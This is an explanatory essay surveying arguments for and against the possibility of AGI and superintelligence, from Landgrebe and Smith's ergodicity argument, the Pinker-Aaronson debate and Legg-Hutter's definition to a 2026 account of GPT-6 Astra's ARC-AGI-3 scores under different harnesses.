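Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. Like Chalmers, they regard the brain as a physical system that obeys natural laws, but they deny that people can build a machine that does what the brain does. They accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and count language models as examples. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a partial model of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures only some of the weather.

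### What ergodicity means

Suppose that a thousand people each toss a fair coin once, and that one person tosses a fair coin a thousand times. Both sets of tosses will be about half heads. This process is ergodic, which means that the average over time in one case equals the average over all possible cases. In symbols, if *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on are successive values of some quantity,

(*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ) / *n* → E[*X*] as *n* grows,

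where E[*X*] is the average over all possible cases.

Now suppose each person draws one of two trick coins and keeps it. One coin has two heads and the other has two tails. Half of all the tosses are still heads, but each person sees only heads or only tails, however long they keep tossing. This process is non-ergodic because the average of one person's tosses does not match the average over everybody.

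Landgrebe and Smith use an example from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which suggests growth of 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins half the time gains one factor of 1.5 for every factor of 0.6, so over time the growth per round is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95. That is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. For players who start with £100, the results are:

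| Rounds | Average over all players | Player who wins half the rounds | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90 | 25% |
| 20 | £265 | £35 | 25% |
| 100 | £13,150 | 52p | 14% |

A few very lucky players keep the average high while most lose nearly everything.

Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning through the samples on which developers train a model. Training looks for a model *f* that makes few errors on *n* examples, each consisting of a situation *x* and the right response *y*. The average error is

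(1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)],

where ℓ measures the error on one example. Statisticians have proved that, with enough examples and a suitably limited choice of models, this figure will probably be close to the average error on new examples from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, a model with a perfect record may fail.

A non-ergodic system can keep the same distribution over time, so Landgrebe and Smith cannot conclude that the distribution will always have changed just because human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic. Someone who holds the two-headed coin, has seen ten heads and predicts another will always be right, because the coin never changes. Landgrebe and Smith's formal definition of ergodicity even starts from systems whose overall distribution stays the same over time. The chances in the gamble are also the same in round 100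 as in round 1, so a program that had learned them from earlier rounds could work out the whole table.

They warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But in that case the argument depends on a separate claim, that human behaviour lacks the regularities a learner would need, and they give no proof of this. The main claims therefore differ greatly in how well anyone has established them:

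| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| In an ergodic system, the average over time equals the average over all possible cases | Theorem, which George Birkhoff proved in 1931 |
| Under suitable conditions, low error on past examples carries over to new ones from the same distribution | Theorem |
| Human intelligence comes from a complex, non-ergodic system | Plausible claim about nature |
| The future of a non-ergodic system always follows a different distribution from its past | False in general, as the trick coins show |
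| Nobody will ever find an adequate model of a complex system | Prediction about mathematics |
| A generally intelligent machine needs such a model | Disputed philosophical claim |

### What networks and computers can do in principle

Believers in AGI can cite theorems about what neural networks can represent. A simple network turns an input *x* into an output *g*(*x*) = *C*σ(*Ax* + *b*), where *A*, *b* and *C* contain adjustable numbers and σ is a fixed curve. George Cybenko and others proved in 1989 that, for suitable curves, such networks are universal approximators. This means that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, however small, some network of this form stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, it seems some network must be able to produce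 it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that the network exists, not that training on limited data will find it. The theorem also concerns a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas natural systems face situations that keep changing. Finally, it assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt for human behaviour.

They are right that the theorem does not show that anyone can train such a network. Their doubt about stable functions is weaker, because a fixed function can produce changing behaviour if its input includes the past. The rule "expect tomorrow's price to equal today's" never changes, but it gives a new forecast whenever the price moves. A person's responses might likewise be a fixed function of everything that has happened to them. That input would keep growing, though, so the theorem would not apply directly.

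A deeper reply to Landgrebe and Smith, drawn from physics, is that if the brain is a finite physical system, a computer should be able to simulate it. This reply builds on the Church-Turing thesis of 1936, which is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains that nobody can strictly prove this thesis, because it gives a precise meaning to an informal idea. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, but Fox notes that ordinary computers can simulate quantum ones, although this may take exponentially longer.

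Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, and that present physics gives only very incomplete models of nature. They add that a computer able to simulate the brain would still need the brain's governing equations and exact starting state. The brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, and nobody can measure all of that. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the principle as a plan for building AGI, because people can know that a computer could run such a simulation without knowing how to write it.

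However, the reply does not show that AGI is impossible. Engineers would need to know the state of every particle only if every particle mattered to intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict its open environment. But a mathematician cannot predict her environment in detail either, and an exact simulation of her brain, with suitable senses and a way to communicate, should be able to do mathematics as well as she can.

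### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, asks what Landgrebe and Smith mean when they write that nobody can model a complex system. He points out that some impossibility claims in mathematics have proofs. For example, no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop, because the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith give this result as an example of mathematical impossibility, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof about AGI in their book. He finds statements that no known or existing kind of mathematics can model complex systems, which better support the claim that nobody can model them yet than the claim that nobody ever could.

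In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. "We are not holding our breath," he added. His doubt is reasonable, but it is a forecast. Dreyfus's forecast about chess and Go also relied on the limits of the methods he knew, and it proved wrong.

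Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith demand too much accuracy. They write that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". He replies that human drivers are not perfect, so the two should be compared by their total number of serious accidents. But the book's own definition of an adequate model is less strict than this example suggests. According to Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), it allows a model to deviate from reality as long as the deviation does not matter for the model's purpose.

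The accuracy needed therefore depends on the purpose. Nobody has an exact general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, but NASA still hit a 160-metre-wide asteroid 7 million miles away and changed its course. This shows that engineers can sometimes do without an exact solution, though it does not refute Landgrebe and Smith, because the solar system is far more regular than a human brain.

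Simon distinguishes between modelling a brain to predict what a particular person will do and modelling one to produce human-level intelligence. Forecasters cannot predict exactly where a particular hurricane will strike a month from now, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AGI would not have to make the same choices as any actual person. The impossibility of an exact copy would matter much more to people who hope to upload their minds to a computer than to a company that wants a machine to do scientific research.

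A machine may not need even a general model of the brain. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human at Go without a model of a Go player. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly answer that Go is a closed game with fixed rules, while their argument concerns open environments. But they still have to show why open environments require a model of the human mind.

### People and machines that keep learning

People also have to act in a changing world on the basis of limited past experience. Simon argues that whether they cope with complex systems therefore depends on what coping means. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather and the stock market, people do not cope. If it means getting by with rough rules, such as packing both sun cream and an umbrella, nobody has shown that computers cannot do it too.

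Landgrebe and Smith maintain that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that intelligence is this ability. But a person who meets a new situation has already spent years learning, and has a brain that evolved over millions of years in other situations. If brains can use that past to deal with something new, then having only a limited sample of the past does not by itself make this impossible. Landgrebe and Smith must then explain what brains do with their experience that no computer could do with its own.

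The book's answer relies on the distinction between complex systems and "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A computer is a logic system, and the book argues that a model made of computable functions is always a model of a logic system. Simon thinks this confuses the machine that runs a model with the thing being modelled. A computer that runs a weather model is as predictable as any other computer, but the model is still about the weather. He also points out that computers can run processes with some of the seven features. Training a neural network, for example, is non-ergodic, because it can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts, and it can be chaotic or nearly so. Simon does not claim to have shown that such features help to produce intelligence.

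The theorem about training and new examples also assumes that learning stops before the machine goes into use. A machine that keeps learning can respond when the distribution changes. Suppose a price has always been £100 and suddenly becomes £200. A program that keeps predicting £100 will be wrong by £100 every day, but one that corrects half of its latest error each day will be wrong by £100, then £50, then £25, and so on, even though its learning rule never changes.

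Such a program needs the world to stay the same long enough to learn from it. If the price jumped unpredictably every day, the program would never catch up, and neither would a human trader. Landgrebe and Smith say they are confident that learning systems cannot remain reliable when the distribution keeps changing, but they do not prove it. To do so, they would need to show that people can exploit some regularities in a changing world that no learning machine could.

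Their worry has some support, such as the amateurs' wins against superhuman Go programs. But Landgrebe and Smith go further and predict that machines will fail on sequences of words that were absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is false, since chatbots regularly answer questions worded in ways that nobody has used before. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that models have some success on tests designed to exclude material they have seen. The prediction is more plausible if it covers only radically new kinds of situations, but then they need to say in advance which situations count.

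A machine could also be worse than people at handling novelty and still make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose that it errs in 1 per cent of familiar cases and 50 per cent of new ones, while a person errs in 5 per cent of familiar cases and 20 per cent of new ones. If one case in ten is new, the machine is wrong 5.9 per cent of the time and the person 6.5 per cent, so an employer might prefer the machine. If one in five is new, the machine does worse, with an error rate of 10.8 per cent against the person's 8 per cent. Even where the machine made fewer mistakes, it would not be superintelligent, because dealing with new problems is an important intellectual ability.

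### Arguments from Gödel, intractability and typical observers

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel shows that people are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. It starts with a formal system *F*, a set of axioms and rules for proving statements about numbers. If *F* includes enough arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a statement *G* that is true exactly when *F* cannot prove it. If *F* is also consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, it cannot prove *G*, and so *G* is true. The argument then runs:

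1. If a person is a machine, some consistent formal system *F* captures everything that person can prove.
2. *F* cannot prove its statement *G*.
3. The person can see that *G* is true.
4. Therefore the person is not a machine.

The standard reply denies that the person can see that *G* is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the person must know that *F* is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and a person has no obvious way to check a system complicated enough to capture all their mathematical thinking. The person may therefore be in the same position as the machine. People also contradict themselves, so the system that describes a person might not be consistent.

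*Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) emphasises that Penrose's final argument is subtler than the simplest version. As *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) outlines it, a person adds the assumption "I am *F*" to the system *F*, then claims to know the corresponding statement *G* for this larger system. But this version still requires people to know that their own mathematical reasoning is sound.

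Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer a different kind of proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thinking may be computation, and ask how long it would take to find a human-like program by learning from data. In their formal version of the task, an engineer receives samples of situations and human responses, and must find a program of limited size that gives human-like responses somewhat more often than chance. They prove that a practical method for this task would also solve problems that nearly all computer scientists believe are intractable, meaning the time needed grows too fast for any computer as the problems get bigger.

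Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers arbitrary distributions of situations and responses, whereas human behaviour may have a structure that makes it easier to learn. A task that is intractable in general can still be manageable in the cases that matter. As Rapaport notes, people can solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, although no known method is fast for all of them. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for the patterns that each learning method is biased towards.

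Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people should expect their own experience to be fairly typical of all conscious experience, past and future. It would not be typical if vast superintelligent minds came to account for most of that experience, so he concludes that people will probably never create such minds. The argument applies only to conscious machines.

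## Pinker and Aaronson on whether "more intelligent than humans" means anything

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build a machine more intelligent than people. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, raises the more basic objection that "more intelligent than people" does not describe anything definite enough to build. In the summer of 2022 he debated this with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. Aaronson posted both rounds on his blog.

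### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In the first round, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker defined intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win would be stupid for a team trying to lose. He concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". On this view, engineers will keep building better devices, each with mechanisms suited to its job, but no device will contain a large amount of intelligence in general. Pinker asked who would care whether the best car driver was also a good babysitter.

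Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence, but he described a machine that almost anyone would call superintelligent. It would say whatever Albert Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. Starting with the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added similar versions of the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all working together. He thought such machines would count as superintelligent if they left people little to do except understand and carry out the machines' ideas.

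Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He argued that Einstein had been wrong about quantum physics and had proposed a world government to prevent war, so a machine that gave such advice in seconds would be no wiser. Pinker also doubted that speed would help science much, partly because experiments take time and the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. There are 2ⁿ theories that are *n* binary digits long, so a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten digits longer in the same time.

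Einstein did not search blindly, and Aaronson pointed out that the imagined machine has his talent for finding shortcuts before anyone speeds it up. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, raised a better doubt in the comments. He expected that a mediocre physicist of 1910 who thought a thousand times faster would have written thousands of mediocre papers. He allowed that a faster Einstein might have produced the great papers within a week, but he saw no way to know how much more would have followed. Even so, a machine that did Einstein's best work in a week would surpass every human physicist. Aaronson included other geniuses to supply the breadth that Einstein lacked.

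### From meaning to likelihood

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a statistic called *g*, for general intelligence. Pinker has defended *g* as a measure of differences between people, so the writer Sarah Constantin asked whether it might also make sense beyond the human range. In the second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker said it would not. He compared *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works or how to build a "supervehicle".

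Pinker's best example was Superman. Anyone can define a "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision, enormous strength and so on, and would recognise it on sight. But no single physiology provides all of these, and taking more steroids wouldn't produce them. Flying machines and X-ray machines already exist, and each uses its own technology.

Aaronson took this as a concession. If people would recognise superintelligence when they saw it, the word has a meaning, and the remaining question is whether such a thing can exist. Like Chalmers, he saw no reason to think that the human brain was near a limit on intelligence, because the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply restrict its size. He answered the Superman comparison with the example of the general-purpose computer, which people use to talk to friends, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. A sceptic in the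 nineteenth century could have mocked the idea of such a device and asked why a single power should enable all of these.

He also offered some evidence that "mathematical ability", at least, refers to something real. Language models had learned arithmetic first, then word problems with several steps, and could not yet do well in elite competitions, though they have since. Schoolchildren progress in the same order. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because word problems require arithmetic, so almost any learner would have to master arithmetic first.

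Pinker's last reply was about costs and benefits. He granted that it is foolish to declare what technology will never do, but he compared a machine that did everything people do to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners predicted in the 1960s, which are physically possible but very hard to make and hardly worth having. Even driving, he noted, had proved hard to automate despite years of heavy investment. He and Aaronson were now disagreeing about a forecast. Pinker still considered superintelligence almost certain never to appear, while Aaronson did not know whether or when it would.

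Aaronson's strongest point does not depend on general intelligence. In the first round, he asked Pinker to suppose that each machine had one narrow goal, such as proving the Riemann Hypothesis or writing a popular book on cognitive science, and was better at it than the best humans. If there were such a machine for every goal, people would be no better off than if one machine did everything.

### Kelly's objection to the ladder

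Five years earlier, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, had attacked the concept in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has found a scale for ranking the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus. He expected machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but he did not expect any single machine to outdo people at everything they do.

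He based that prediction on the claim that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. This may be true, but a superintelligence only has to beat people, not every specialised machine, and people face trade-offs of their own and have a brain of fixed size. Similarly, a modern phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera but outperforms most of the separate gadgets of 1990.

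Kelly also criticised what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss an example, missing answers in opinion polls. If pollsters contact 1,000 voters and only 20 reply, 12 of whom favour a certain candidate, her support among the 1,000 could be anything from 1.2 to 99.2 per cent. No analyst, however intelligent, can narrow that range without making an assumption about the 980 who did not reply or using some other kind of data. This limits what a superintelligence could achieve, but it limits people too, so it does not affect whether a machine could be better than they are.

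### When the weights decide the order

Kelly's many dimensions cause trouble only for some comparisons. Suppose a person scores 60 in mathematics, 70 in translation and 80 in negotiation, and a machine scores 95, 90 and 40. A later machine scores 95, 90 and 85. The overall scores depend on how much each subject counts:

| Weights for mathematics, translation, negotiation | Person | Machine | Later machine |
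|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70 | 75 | 90 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 72.5 | 66.25 | 88.75 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 77 | 50.5 | 86.5 |

If mathematics and translation count equally, the person is ahead of the original machine whenever negotiation counts for more than about 41 per cent of the total. Anyone who calls that machine more intelligent than the person therefore has to defend a choice of weights. But the later machine is ahead whatever the weights, because it leads on all three tasks, by 35, 20 and 5 points. Changing the marking scale wouldn't put the person ahead either, as long as better work still gets higher marks.

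Kelly and Pinker can therefore object to ranking minds whose strengths differ, but not to saying that a machine is better at every task on a list. The usual definition of superintelligence is slightly weaker. It requires superiority at *almost* all intellectual tasks, so we have to count them, and the count depends on how we divide them. The original machine wins at two tasks out of three. If someone divides negotiation into eight separate skills and the machine is bad at all of them, it wins at two out of ten.

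### Legg and Hutter's definition

Pinker claimed in 2022 that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would consist of. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had done so fifteen years before. Their informal definition is close to Pinker's own: Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formula, the intelligence of an agent *π* is

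Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum covers every environment *μ*, such as a game or puzzle, whose behaviour a computer could generate. *V* is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. *K* is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra digit halves the environment's weight. IBM's Deep Blue scores very low because it succeeds in only one environment, and a rather complicated one. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

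The weights favor simpler environments. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Dominitz and Manski reply that they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. The preference is also so strong that, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that need 100 or fewer digits, even though almost all environments need more.

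A program's length also depends on the programming language. If, in one language, the shortest descriptions of mathematics, translation and negotiation take 5, 6 and 7 digits, the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1 and the original machine beats the person by about 86 to 66. In a language where the lengths are 7, 6 and 5, the person wins by about 74 to 62. Two extra digits divide a weight by four, so the choice of language can reverse the result. Legg and Hutter had argued that the choice hardly matters, because translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of digits.

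Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that the agent with the highest possible score in one language can come close to the lowest possible score in another. They call the measure "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that looking for the most natural language still requires choosing what counts as natural. Pinker was wrong that nobody had defined general intelligence, but this definition does not produce the single quantity he doubted existed.

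Leike and Hutter also prove that if the list of tasks includes every environment a computer could generate, no agent can do at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. Some environment will always reward exactly what the weaker agent does, just as losing counts as success for Pinker's basketball team that wants to lose. This limits the case of the later machine, because a machine can be better than people at everything only on a list of tasks that somebody has chosen. People mostly agree that the list should include curing a disease and leave out losing at basketball.

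### Machines larger than people

On 1 April 2017 nine researchers, including Max Tegmark, published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody of these and other objections. The paper "proves" that no machine could be larger than a human. They argue that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and that any machine will surely be larger than a human on some measures and smaller on others. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed people in narrow dimensions.

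A cargo ship is larger than a person on every measure anyone would use, so the fact that size has many measures does not rule out machines larger than people. The parody thus defeats Kelly's step from "intelligence has many dimensions" to "smarter than humans is meaningless". It also defeats one form of the Luddite-fear critique, which infers that a belief is false from how it originated. Garfinkel and colleagues mock that inference by explaining that evolution taught people to fear large rivals and concluding that large machines are impossible. Another of their mock arguments is that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. This is true of size but does not show how large machines can get, and the equivalent claim about chess is false, since the best programs came to do better without human partners.

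The comparison fails in other ways. Size has agreed units, such as metres and tonnes, so anyone can measure a ship without first deciding which tasks matter. A longer ship also tends to be heavier, whereas a chess program can improve for decades without learning to translate. And people had seen whales and mountains before they built anything large, but they have never met anything more intelligent than themselves. The parody shows that some arguments against superintelligence are invalid, but their conclusion could still be true.

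### Strange intelligence

Philosophers have since developed Kelly's picture without concluding, as he does, that the comparison is meaningless. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call human intelligence "familiar" and machine intelligence "strange", meaning that it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. They accept a definition much like Legg and Hutter's but reject any single score. They write that if one model of general intelligence gives a system 3.56, another equally plausible model will give a very different number.

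They argue that a program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, as optical illusions show, and nobody concludes from those that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score, like skill at chess, is little evidence of a machine's other abilities. The superhuman Go programs that lost to amateurs had this mixture of strengths and blind spots.

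Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that machines with such uneven abilities are much more likely than a superintelligence that surpasses people at practically everything. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture. This forecast does not follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. Machines with a different architecture are likely to have different weaknesses, but developers can look for these and try to repair them, as they have done in Go with mixed success so far.

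### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI disagreed over the same question. Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In his view, people only think their intelligence is general, because the term describes what humans happen to be good at. His example was chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they cannot remember enough positions to search through them.

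Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. The no-free-lunch theorem supports this. Any rule for predicting the next coin toss is right exactly half the time when averaged over every possible sequence of heads and tails, so it can do better on some sequences only by doing worse on others. But the real world is not a random choice from all possible worlds. Aaronson had made this point in 2022, writing that what matters is how well a learner exploits the structure of its surroundings.

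Hassabis mainly argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This kind of generality is real, but it implies little about ability. A person could carry out Deep Blue's search with pencil and paper, but at one position a second they would need more than six years to do what the machine did in one second. Hassabis's better reply to the chess example was that it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

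LeCun still wanted to build superhuman machines, as his paper with Goldfeder shows, and Hassabis could defend the concept without thinking that anyone had achieved general intelligence in a machine. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that both men doubted language models alone would get there. Later in the year, according to The Decoder, Hassabis said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, while LeCun still denied that language models were intelligent. LeCun's test, which testers can try to apply, was whether a system can solve new problems without any prior training.

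## GPT-6 Astra and the makers' claims of 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from March 2026, is meant to test something like the ability LeCun asked for. On 3 September OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9 per cent on it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended his briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

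### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas, such as knowing that objects persist, move and bump into each other. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private.

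The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine needs *a*, it earns roughly

(*h* / *a*)².

A machine that takes 20 actions to complete a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes 30 scores 11 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the marks and the last a third. Thinking between actions does not lower the score.

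To set the human baseline, the foundation invited 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about another way of running such games, notes that the foundation did not select them for any special skill. Ten people tried each game without having played it before, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

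The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If ten people play and five finish, in 10, 12, 15, 22 and 40 actions, the baseline is 15. The launch version used a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In this example, that would be 12. A machine that took 15 actions would score 64 per cent under the old rule and 100 per cent under the new one.

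### Two scores for one model

The foundation tested Astra on the 55 private games that it uses for commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two harnesses and several settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
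| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference comes from memory. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the record when it gets too long. Its 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness's 62.7 per cent run.

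OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of 7.8 per cent, and OpenAI reported 38.3 per cent with its own settings. The second score is nearly five times the first, rather than three times as in the title, so the two probably come from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, if the company reports them and their cost.

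Chollet had good reason to make this distinction. In an early trial, a harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another. Most of the skill in the first game evidently came from the people who designed the harness. OpenAI says that nobody designed its settings for ARC-AGI-3. If that is true, they do not have this fault.

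The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, against 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8 per cent for Sol. But OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9 per cent for Astra in the same row as its rivals' Standard scores, and explains in a footnote that Astra's score came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the misleading comparison. It also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia, so Astra may not be the only model that can do this with help.

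The Provider Adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. With it, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores of less than half of 1 per cent for the leading models of the time, so Astra was a very large advance by either of its scores.

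### From a score to a claim of AGI

OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. The foundation agreed that this was a milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games cover only a small part of that, because each has fixed rules and a definite goal. Passing them is therefore necessary for AGI by this definition, but not sufficient. Toby Walsh made the same point in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, and doubted that a single test for something general could ever exist.

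Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, has argued for years that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world. Astra wrote itself compact notes in a kind of algebra that recorded where objects were and how they behaved, and Marcus called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

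Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, said that "AGI has arrived". Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and that Astra met only one or two of ten criteria for AGI. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus drew up these criteria with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and they are a proposal, not an accepted standard. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester counters that several of them describe something more like superintelligence. Marcus was right to ask for a definition, but his own count also depends on a definition that others reject.

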